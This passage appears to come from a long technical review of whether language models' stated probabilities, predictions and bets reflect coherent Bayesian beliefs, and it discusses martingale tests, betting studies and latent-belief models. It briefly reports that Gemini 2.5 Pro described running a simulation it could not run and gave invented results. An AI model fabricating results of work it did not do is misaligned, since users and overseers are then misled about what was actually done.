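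Without reasoning, all five open models soon departed from Bayes' rule in both tests. They eventually gave the correct hypothesis at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. In one protein example, Gemma 4 31B gave two classes probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357 instead of the correct 0.967 and 0.033. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct values, and in the animal game it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

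Reasoning wasn't enough for protein tasks that have no exact solution on paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly stated that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results, giving one class a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.26. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came within 0.015 of the right probability for all four classes.

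The protein results show that a model can calculate a posterior from numbers in its prompt, but not that its own beliefs follow Bayes' rule. The animal game is more relevant to belief because the model supplies the likelihoods itself. Longer reasoning may not improve coherence further. Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence across different wordings of the same question, and the two most coherent models reasoned the least.

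### When the non-Bayesian answer is better

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compare several ways for a model to take in evidence. They use the *information processing gap*, which goes back to a 1988 paper by Arnold Zellner. If q is the distribution a model states after the evidence, Zellner's gap is

KL(q, posterior computed from the prior and the likelihood)

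and is zero only if q follows Bayes' rule. Some of the methods came close to zero, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian ones.

*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains that the gap measures how well an answer fits the prior and the likelihood, not how close it is to the truth, so q can be wrong even when the gap is zero. Suppose a model estimates that half of all patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If only 10% of healthy people actually test positive, the right answer is 0.90. A model that directly answers 0.90 is then correct, even though its answer is inconsistent with its own prior and likelihood.

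Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models have misspecified probabilistic models of the world. That follows if the language models use the likelihoods they state. But the model in the example might use a good estimate of the test's accuracy for the diagnosis and report that estimate badly when asked for a percentage. Its belief would then be coherent, and only the stated percentage would be wrong.

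Other studies disagree on whether a model's direct answer is more accurate than one computed from its other answers. The computed posterior was more accurate for six of the seven models that Pal and colleagues tested, and in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, totals from small groups were often more accurate than direct answers. But in Potash's test, the answer computed from the parts was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Which answer is more accurate probably depends on whether the model knows more about the parts or the whole. To find out which answer reflects the model's belief, a researcher would have to test which better predicts what the model does, such as whether it recommends treatment at a threshold of 0.80.

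## Does a model's sequence of predictions imply a posterior?

Researchers can also look for a posterior without asking a model about the coin's bias. The model's successive predictions as the record grows contain information about its posterior that a single prediction lacks. For example, Beta(8,4) and Beta(2,1) give the same probability of heads on the next toss, but different probabilities for the following toss once that result is known. Under certain conditions, the sequence of predictions determines the posterior completely, even if nothing inside the model represents the bias.

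### When order doesn't matter

A forecaster treats a sequence of tosses as *exchangeable* if they give every ordering of the same results the same probability. For example, under Beta(8,4), heads then tails has probability 8/12 × 4/13 and tails then heads has probability 4/12 × 8/13, both about 0.205.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for sequences of any length, the forecaster's probabilities are exactly those of a Bayesian who believes in a fixed bias r and has some prior over it:

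P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | r) · ... · p(xₙ | r) · p(r) dr

The forecaster does not need a concept of r. Even a lookup table would qualify if it had an entry for every possible record and the entries were consistent with one another in this way.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies this to models that predict text. In an exchangeable sequence, the coin's bias r is the share of heads in an endless series of tosses. Uncertainty about r is then the same as uncertainty about the unseen tosses, so a model that generates those tosses is in effect drawing a value of r from its posterior. This argument needs only exchangeability, whereas Xie and colleagues needed assumptions about pretraining documents to reach a similar conclusion. But nothing in a language model's design guarantees exchangeability, because the model processes text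 in order and tracks positions.

### The martingale condition

Nobody can check every ordering of a long record. A weaker condition is easier to test: the current forecast must equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Forecasts with this property form a *martingale*. From 2/3, Beta(8,4) moves to 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails, and

2/3 · 9/13 + 1/3 · 8/13 = 2/3

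Now suppose a model also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.80 after heads and 0.60 after tails. The average is 0.733, so the model fails. It gives the eleventh toss a 0.667 chance of landing heads and the twelfth a 0.733 chance, although it has seen no new tosses in between. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls this an "introspective hallucination", because the model's prediction changes, on average, based only on its own guesses.

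A program that writes one result after another always assigns coherent probabilities to whole sequences, so 0.667 and 0.733 could both be part of one distribution, unlike probabilities for two exclusive election results that sum to 110%. They conflict only with the premise that both results are independent tosses of the same coin. Both predictions could be reasonable if there were reason to suspect someone of gradually rigging the game. A fair test therefore has to state the premise in the prompt, as Falck and colleagues do.

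Passing the test doesn't guarantee a sensible posterior either. For example, a forecaster that always moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards the latest result passes at every step. From 2/3, it moves to 0.70 after heads and 0.60 after tails, which average to 2/3 when weighted by its own forecast. But heads then tails takes it to 0.63, while tails then heads takes it to 0.64, so its forecast depends on the order of the results. And because it still moves a tenth of the way however long the record gets, its forecasts approach 0 or 1 in the long run. It behaves as if the coin will end up always landing heads or always landing tails, which is absurd after 7 heads and 3 tails.

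### Letting the model continue the record

*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) turned the idea into a method. For the coin, the model predicts the eleventh toss, and a program draws a result from that prediction and adds it to the record. The model then predicts the twelfth toss from the longer record, and so on. After perhaps a thousand tosses, the researcher notes the share of heads and starts again from the original ten tosses. The distribution of these shares over many runs is the *martingale posterior*. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2025) notes that it equals the ordinary Bayesian posterior if the sequence is exchangeable. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would therefore recover Beta(8,4), which has a standard deviation of 0.13.

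Shorter continuations blur the picture, because chance affects the share of heads even when the bias is fixed. With m tosses per continuation,

variance of the share = variance of r + (average of r(1 − r)) / m

The table shows what a researcher would find with 20 tosses per continuation.

| How the model continues the record | Standard deviation of the share of heads |
|---|---|
| Updates from Beta(2,1) | 0.25 |
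| Updates from Beta(8,4) | 0.17 |
| Treats the bias as certainly 2/3 | 0.11 |
| Arranges the list to contain about two thirds heads | near 0 |

The last row is a real risk, because GPT-4o wrote nearly the same list each time in tests by Jang and colleagues. If we applied this method to such lists, the model would look completely certain of the bias when it had only matched the proportions.

### Coins, numbers and patients

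Falck and colleagues motivate their tests with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have finished treatment. The company running the trial could have a language model generate the other 50 results many times, and continue only if the drug does well enough on average. If the martingale condition fails, the forecast for patient 51 can depend on whether the model generates the later patients' results first.

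They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three simulated tasks, though not every model on every task. In the first, the prompt described independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and listed 20, 50 or 100 results, and the model continued the list 200 times. The second used numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The third listed whether each patient had a fever and whether they were diagnosed with a disease. 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the rest had the disease.

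One check compared the average result in the first half of each continuation with the average in the second half. Another tested whether each result was related to the next one in the same way as to later ones. Falck and colleagues simulated a Bayesian doing the same task and counted a failure when the model's score on a check fell outside the range that contained 95% of the simulations.

In the coin tests, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the original record, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures were more frequent when the continuation was twice as long as the record. At ten times the record's length, which was tested only with the open models, the results drifted steadily towards 1, the symbol for one side of the coin.

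The other tasks were harder. With a true mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 passed, but its numbers had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows the variance is 1 must predict with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. In the patient task, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

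Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the spread of the continuations shrank as the record grew. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer. An unusual prior could explain only part of this. GPT-3.5 was too certain after a few tosses, which would require a strong prior near the true bias. Such a prior can't explain why it was too uncertain after many tosses.

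Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the context is not Bayesian. This follows if "Bayesian" means exact Bayesian inference about independent data. The long continuations are weaker evidence against an approximate posterior, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. To allow for this, Falck and colleagues discarded outlying runs and put more weight on short continuations.

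A model can also fail the test when its belief is sound but its readout is distorted. Suppose its belief correctly moves from 2/3 to 9/13 after heads or 8/13 after tails, but the odds given by its option probabilities are the square of the odds it believes. The probability it gives for heads then starts at 0.80 and moves to 0.835 after heads or 0.719 after tails, for a weighted average of 0.812. The gap is only 0.012, but each generated head becomes further evidence for heads, so long continuations tend towards all heads or, less often, all tails. This distortion would fit the finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study with instruction training, generally did worst. It wouldn't by itself explain a drift that always goes towards 1.

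### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the effects of order rule out an exact posterior. They ask instead how much those effects cost a forecaster. Take all the orderings of a record with the same number of heads, let b be the Bayesian prediction, and let q̄ be the model's prediction averaged over the orderings. Then

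average of KL(b, prediction for one ordering) = KL(b, q̄) + J

where J is the extra loss from using a single arbitrary ordering, and is never negative. For example, if a model predicts heads with probability 0.77 when the heads come late in the record and 0.57 when they come early, the average is 0.67 and almost exactly right. A forecaster who used one ordering at random would still lose 0.034 bits per toss, all of it due to order.

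The actual losses were smaller. After 256 zeros and ones, the predictions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B diverged from the Bayesian predictions by 0.020 and 0.011 bits. For the 7B model, this corresponds to an average error of about 0.04 in the probability of the next symbol. Averaging over orderings reduced the divergence to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits.

Any sensible method gives nearly the right answer after 256 observations, so the short records are more informative. With only four observations of a process with four possible symbols, the averaged predictions were still 0.12 to 0.13 bits from the Bayesian ones, but they were much further from the raw frequencies. That comparison rules out a model that simply counts. But raw frequencies give zero probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet, and any rule that leaves some probability for new symbols would avoid this error.

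The order effects seem to come from how models encode positions. When Chlon and colleagues gave every example the same position numbers, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, though the predictions became slightly worse. Small networks they trained without position information gave the same prediction for every ordering.

For measurement, this suggests shuffling the record and averaging the answers. But as with averaging over several branches of reasoning, the result may be a belief that the model doesn't hold in any single conversation. Shuffling also doesn't remove the failures that Falck and colleagues found, because they had already shuffled the observed tosses before each continuation. A bigger difference between the two studies is where the next result comes from. In the tests with zeros and ones, the researchers supply every observation, so new data correct a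 slightly wrong prediction, whereas a model that continues its own record gets no new data to correct its errors.

### Answering one question a hundred times

Language models rarely have to predict coin flips. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer the same question repeatedly in one context. They read the model's exact probability for each option at every step, which avoids the sampling error in the earlier tests.

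Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities on a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options, drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The early drift violates the martingale condition. The later stability is necessary for a martingale but, as Kim and colleagues say, doesn't prove that the sequence is one. An average can stay constant while half the runs settle on A and the other half on B.

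They suggest that the list of earlier answers gives the model a summary of its uncertainty. The list repeats one answer if the model strongly favours it, and is mixed if the model is uncertain. Once the list is long enough, the predictions stabilise around a distribution that they call the model's "true" belief.

The model could also just be copying earlier answers. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down in every run, and its average across runs is one half at every step. The draws are exchangeable, and their probabilities match the predictions of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. So no amount of data from undisturbed lists could distinguish a model that copies randomly chosen earlier answers from one that learns from them.

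The instructions make the belief interpretation harder to defend. The prompt told Llama to choose a probability for each option and write 100 independent draws, without conditioning on its previous answers. A model that followed these instructions would give the same probabilities at every step. It would pass the test trivially, and its martingale posterior would be a single point. Any change in the probabilities shows the influence of earlier answers, which the model was told to ignore and which contain no new evidence about the question.

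In a more revealing test, Kim and colleagues asked the question normally in separate contexts and started the list with one or five of the resulting answers. These "seeds" reduced the drift and changed the accuracy of the final distribution.

| CommonsenseQA accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 57.4% |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74.0% | 60.0% |
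| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 73.0% |

Seeding the list with a single earlier answer raised Llama's accuracy by 24 points. The starting point shouldn't matter this much if repetition gradually uncovered a stable belief. The result fits better with the first few entries setting the proportions for the rest of the list. The unseeded lists may have started badly because the prompt included sample outputs unrelated to the question, such as a mixture of C and A.

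Kim and colleagues seeded the list only with the model's own answers, so their test can't distinguish copying from belief. A better test would seed the list with answers that the model rarely gives. If the later probabilities moved to those answers and stayed there, copying would be the better explanation. If they returned to the model's usual distribution, that would be good evidence of a belief.

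They also fine-tuned the models to make early predictions match later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. As with the models that Arabi and colleagues trained, this consistency is weaker evidence of a belief.

### The implied distribution and the stated one

If a model's predictions imply a distribution, we can compare it with the one the model gives when prompted directly. Capstick and colleagues made this comparison for medical prediction models instead of coins. They took the mixture of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to their 100 wordings of each task as the stated prior. It included a distribution for every coefficient, such as the effect of blood pressure on the risk of heart disease.

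To find the implied prior, they made up 25 patients with random measurements and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to predict each outcome as a linear model would. They then solved for the coefficients that best fitted its predictions. For example, if a model predicts 0 when both measurements are 0, 3 when only the first is 1, and 1 when only the second is 1, the coefficients are 3 and 1. They repeated this five times for each wording, which gave 500 sets of coefficients. To find the implied posterior, they added 25 real patients to the prompt and repeated the procedure. They compared the result with the posterior obtained by using Bayes' rule to update the implied prior on the same real patients.

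The table gives the energy statistic for both comparisons, on its scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1.

| Task | Stated and implied prior | Implied posterior and Bayes' rule | Predictions still roughly linear with real patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 | not tested (private data) | – |
| Diabetes progression | 0.38 | 0.02 | yes |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 | 0.01 | no |
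| Heart disease | 0.18 | 0.04 | yes |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 | 0.06 | no |

For two normal distributions of equal width, a statistic of 0.04 corresponds to centres about 0.4 standard deviations apart, 0.19 to one standard deviation, and 0.39 to about 1.7. This is only a rough guide, because the real comparisons involve 4 to 30 coefficients at once.

The stated and implied priors differ most clearly in where they are centred. Many implied coefficients are close to zero, as if GPT-3.5-turbo had no information about which measurements matter, while the stated ones are usually clearly positive or negative. Capstick and colleagues think the model probably has this information but can't use it when it predicts, although they say the stated prior may misrepresent the model's knowledge.

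The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because even a consistent model could produce a gap. Suppose a model believes that a coefficient is about 1, give or take 0.5. Its best predictions always use the average, 1, so a line fitted to them has a coefficient of 1 in every run. The stated prior then has a spread that the implied prior lacks, which gives an energy statistic of 0.29 even though the model has a single belief. The statistics for heart disease and hypothyroidism are below 0.29.

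The same problem affects the test of updating. If a perfect Bayesian always predicted with the average coefficient, the implied prior would be a single point, which Bayes' rule would not move. But if the real patients changed the average, the implied posterior would be a different point, and the energy statistic would be 1, its highest value. So a model could update correctly and still fail the test. Capstick and colleagues consider only the diabetes result consistent with Bayes' rule. They see a visible mismatch for heart disease, and they don't trust the fitted coefficients for the other two tasks. A long series of sampled outcomes would avoid the single-point problem, because each run could settle on its own coefficients, as each continuation of the coin record settles on its own share of heads. But Capstick and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses most of that variation.

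The implied prior also depends on assuming that the model's predictions are a linear function of the inputs. Capstick and colleagues checked this with a made-up task whose exact equation, y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, was in the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo stated priors tightly centred on 2, −1 and 1, but its predictions were often wrong and it avoided negative numbers. Coefficients fitted to such predictions reflect the model's poor arithmetic more than any belief about the equation.

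A coin would make a cleaner comparison, because it needs no arithmetic and the only assumption is that the coin's bias is fixed. A researcher could ask for a distribution over the bias in one conversation and have the model continue the record of tosses in 200 others. If the stated distribution is Beta(8,4), the share of heads in the next 20 tosses should average 2/3 across the 200 continuations, with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

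## Can one degree of belief explain both stated probabilities and decisions?

Pal and colleagues tested whether language models bet in line with their own probabilities, using 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They obtained each event's probability from seven models in two ways, as a written number and from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. In another prompt, they gave the model a market probability and an imaginary 100 dollars, and required it to bet. A model should bet on "yes" if its own probability is higher than the market's, and on "no" if it is lower.

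No model bet with its own forecast in more than 79% of cases, and some, including the GPT models, bet against their forecasts in a majority of cases. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of wealth, the amounts most models bet were also further from the stakes their forecasts implied than if they had bet nothing. For this goal, the right stake on "yes" is a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of the money, where p is the model's probability and m the market's. With p = 0.554 and m = 0.454, that is 18.3 dollars out of 100.

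In bets on a fair coin priced at 0.25 or 0.75, the stronger models (GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models) staked exactly the right amount, and every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side.

But this test checks whether the values are equal, and a model with a single belief can fail it. Suppose a model believes an event has a 0.60 chance, its option probabilities exaggerate this to 0.77, and the market price is 0.70. The model would bet "no" if it acted on its belief, even though its option probabilities imply a "yes" bet. Random variation between runs can also cause a mismatch. If a model states 0.50, the price is 0.454, and its belief varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, its belief in the next run will fall below the price about a third of the time.

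Random noise around a single belief can't push the match below 50%, so something systematic must have affected the bets or the forecasts. One possible cause is the published betting prompt, which contains a single worked example where the right bet is on "yes", whereas the coin prompt has one example for each side. A model that copied the example would bet on "yes" too often, whatever it believed. It would also bet consistently, which fits the finding that models' betting directions under two different goals correlated at about 85 to 90%. Pal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

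The GPT models did much better on a test of rank order, which checks whether a model defends an answer more often when it is more confident, as a consistent model should. Pal and colleagues challenged each model's reply with statements such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer. The rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.04 using option probabilities and 0.59 using sampled answers.

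### Two tests that need no utility function

A researcher has to know a model's preferences to say that its bet contradicts its belief. Yamin and colleagues avoid this requirement by testing properties that must hold whatever the model's preferences are. In one context, they ask the model for the probability that a patient is ill, and in another, they ask it for a decision. They then compare both answers with whether the patient is actually ill.

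Their first condition is that, once we know the stated probability, knowing the decision should not help us predict who is ill. If a doctor considers two patients equally likely to be ill, any difference in how the doctor treats them must come from something other than beliefs about their illness. The doctor may hate missing a diagnosis, or sometimes choose at random, but these traits apply equally to both patients, so they can't make the doctor treat the sicker one more often. The argument covers every agent that tends to choose actions with higher expected utility, whatever its utility function, and some agents that don't maximise expected utility, such as risk-averse ones that exaggerate small probabilities.

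The second condition is that choices must shift in step with belief. With two actions, this just means that treatment becomes more common as the stated probability rises. With three, the researcher gives each action a a number dₐ for how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and computes

m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) · dₐ

where qₐ(p) is the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model chooses action a. For a near-rational agent, m(p) never falls as p rises. For instance, let d be 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for diagnosing health. If the shares are 10%, 30% and 60% at a low probability and 60%, 30% and 10% at a high one, m rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Nobody knows the model's real values of d, so the test searches for any values that would make m rise throughout. A model fails only if no such values exist.

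Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent who really held the stated beliefs would produce the same data. They describe meeting the conditions as closer to failing to refute the reports than to proving them true, since a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully could also meet them.

The first test makes a substantial assumption, that preferences don't depend on the patient's details. Suppose a model underestimates the risk for older patients but treats them readily because guidelines recommend it. Its decisions will then contain information about illness that its stated probabilities lack, even though it has no hidden knowledge of the risk. Yamin and colleagues choose to count the guidelines' influence as part of the model's belief, because nobody could distinguish it from hidden knowledge by looking at behaviour.

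### Violations in four medical tasks

The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two used real patient and survey data, and the other two used probability models that an expert in children's medicine had built. The language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition. To measure by how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true state from the stated probability alone, and then from both the stated probability and the decision. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error. A negative number means adding the decision made the predictions worse.

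| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 15.2 |

A 5% reduction in squared error can reflect a sizeable difference between patients, although Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of illness, then diagnoses half of them as ill. If 40% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others are ill, taking the model's decisions into account lowers the squared error from 0.21 to 0.20, or about 5%. If those rates are 50% and 10%, the reduction is 19%. So on heart disease, even strong models' decisions revealed a lot that their stated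 probabilities didn't.

Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match the true rates of illness didn't help. Recalibration only relabels or merges the numbers, so it can't add information about a patient.

The models did better on the second condition. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly satisfied it, and six were consistent with a weak version, in which choices may stay the same as belief rises. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it, and the violation was small. Llama had the largest violations of the first condition, yet its average score on the second was higher than GPT-5's at either effort level. Llama's decisions generally followed its stated probabilities, but those probabilities left out much of the information in its decisions.

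### One number behind sixteen answers

Both studies take the stated probability as the belief and test whether decisions fit it. Smolin and Wilder instead treat it as one noisy measurement among several. They infer one latent belief z per case from 16 answers, which they assume are independent once z is known. In their model, stated probabilities scatter around z, with less spread when the parameter φ is larger, and the log-odds of a "yes" are α + β · logit(z). Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every case, so only z can vary between cases.

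The experiments tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient profile and judges whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a transcript of Werewolf, a party game with secret roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a survey experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

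Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely the event is, with the answer given as a number, in words or as a choice between ranges. One asks for a decision without stating when to act. The other 12 ask for a decision and state the probability at which acting breaks even. This probability is 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, and each value is framed as a probability threshold, as a ratio of costs and as a bet.

### Working out z for one patient

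Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability that a patient has kidney disease. It then refuses a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 0.20, so a model that believed 0.30 should accept it. When told to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, the model decides not to screen, which is consistent with 0.30.

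To keep the arithmetic short, suppose z is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, all equally likely at first, and φ is 20. For the decisions, suppose β is 2 and each α makes the model act half the time when z equals the break-even probability. Multiplying the three likelihoods for each z and rescaling gives the last column.

| z | Likelihood of stating 0.30 | Chance of refusing the bet | Chance of not screening | Product | Probability of z |
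|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 3.83 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 34% |
| 0.4 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.01 | below 1% |

The average of z is 0.24. It would have been 0.32 from the stated probability alone, so the two refusals lowered the estimate. We can also predict the answer to a bet we haven't seen the model respond to. If the bet wins 9 points or loses 1, averaging the chance of acceptance over the last column gives 84%, compared with 92% using only the stated probability.

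A model with a belief of 0.3 would refuse the bet a quarter of the time, so the refusal doesn't count as a contradiction here. It is also some evidence that the model's belief is lower than it stated. Smolin and Wilder do the same calculation over all values of z between 0 and 1. They estimate φ, α, β and the starting distribution of z from other cases.

### Predicting answers the researchers held back

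For each model and domain, the researchers fitted the formulas on most of the cases and kept about 100 for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers to the probability questions. They measured success by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing.

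For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed a general ranking of the models' capabilities. Smolin and Wilder dropped every case with an unreadable answer, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but hardly any for the best models.

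These predictions benefit from formulas fitted to the model's answers to the same prompt in other cases. A harder test uses one α and one β for all 12 decisions with a stated break-even probability, so the formula can adjust for that probability but not for the framing. Smolin and Wilder fitted this formula on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, for example predicting bets from thresholds and costs. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models, the ranking of cases stayed close to perfect, and the predictions still explained about 60 to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

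A researcher studying the best models may not need all 16 prompts. For these models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the other 15 answers combined, counting only performance above guessing. For example, if the other 15 answers predict a decision with a concordance of 0.95 and the stated probability alone reaches 0.91, subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing gives a share of 0.41/0.45, or 91%. For weak models, a stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

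### Where models draw the line

The formula for decisions also gives the belief at which a model is as likely to act as not, which is the value of z where α + β · logit(z) = 0. With α = 1.4 and β = 2, that value is 0.33. If the prompt said to act at 20%, this model's threshold for acting is too high.

GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B were further from the instructed ones, and they also depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs or a threshold.

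Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. If losses counted double, the break-even probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% would become 9.5%, 18%, 33% and 50%, so a consistent dislike of losses would produce a recognisable pattern. Some models do have stable attitudes to risk, according to *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026). But if a model accepts a threshold of 20% in one prompt and acts at 33% in an equivalent bet, its behaviour still depends on how the choice is described, even if we attribute the difference to risk aversion.

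We can't tell from a single refused bet whether the model is cautious or thinks the event is unlikely. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different losses combined with different beliefs can explain the same choice. Smolin and Wilder resolve this by assuming that stated probabilities equal z on average. If a model always overstates its beliefs, all of its inferred thresholds will be too high. The differences between framings are more reliable, because an error in the scale of z would shift the thresholds for bets, costs and instructed probabilities together.

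### Could something other than a belief fit?

High concordance doesn't show that a model's stated probabilities and decisions agree in value. A model that always used a 50% threshold when told to use 20% could still get a perfect score in the main test, because its fitted α would absorb the error. The transfer tests and the inferred thresholds are better evidence of agreement in value, and only the most capable models do well on them.

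The answers might also reflect two quantities, such as how likely the disease is and how serious it seems. Smolin and Wilder tested this by giving each case two latent numbers instead of one. They also tried keeping one number but replacing the straight lines in the formulas with flexible rising curves. Neither change made a detectable difference to predictions across the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is good evidence that one number is enough for these prompts.

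This doesn't show what the number represents. A bias shared by all the answers, such as a tendency to answer "yes" for long patient records, would become part of z, so a second number wouldn't improve the predictions. A preference for the letter A is a less likely explanation. In all 13 decisions, A meant acting as if the event were true, for example by screening the patient. But in the two multiple-choice probability questions, A was the lowest option, and the numerical question had no letters. A preference for A would therefore make the decisions and the probability answers disagree.

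The prompts may also have encouraged agreement by telling the model to reason before every answer. A model could write down a probability each time and then compare it with the threshold. Its stated probabilities would then predict its decisions because it makes those decisions by stating a probability. An interpretationist would call this acting on a belief, but the result may not carry over to decisions that a model makes without reasoning.

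Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of Yamin and colleagues' first test, with z in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the connection between decisions and true outcomes that remained after accounting for z averaged less than 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. The test is lenient because they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested. The measured connection is also close to zero whenever z almost determines the decision, as it does for the best models.

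All of this concerns yes-or-no events, one at a time. You can't tell from one number per case whether a model's probabilities for different events are coherent, or how its belief would change with new evidence. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their decision tests didn't necessarily obey the law of total probability.

### Why the findings differ

Yamin and colleagues reject the idea that the stated probability fully summarizes belief for every model and task they tested, while Smolin and Wilder find that it is nearly sufficient for the best models. Both can be right, because a measurement that captures 90% of the useful information still leaves some out, and a statistical test with enough data will detect the rest.

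Noise in the reports would be enough to cause violations. Suppose a model believes that patients in one group have a 0.2 chance of illness and patients in another have a 0.4 chance, but noise leads it to state 0.3 for both. If its beliefs are accurate and it diagnoses illness only in the second group, the result is the same 5% reduction in error as in the earlier example. In Yamin and colleagues' study, repeated answers to one prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.10, so noise could account for much of the average violation for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

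A single degree of belief can't easily explain the largest violations. Llama's stated probabilities for diabetes varied by only 0.04 between repetitions, yet its decisions reduced the error by about 30%. The heart disease results for GPT-5 with minimal effort and for DeepSeek also look too large to explain this way, unless the real risk rises much more steeply than the models' beliefs. In these cases, the decisions probably depend on something that the stated probabilities leave out.

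Reasoning is another difference between the studies. Yamin and colleagues asked for two lines and no extra text, so a model that doesn't reason privately had to answer at once. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show how much this can matter. They give models data from which the correct probability follows, along with the costs of each mistake, and split the cost of bad decisions into two parts:

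total loss = loss from a wrong stated probability + loss from not acting on it

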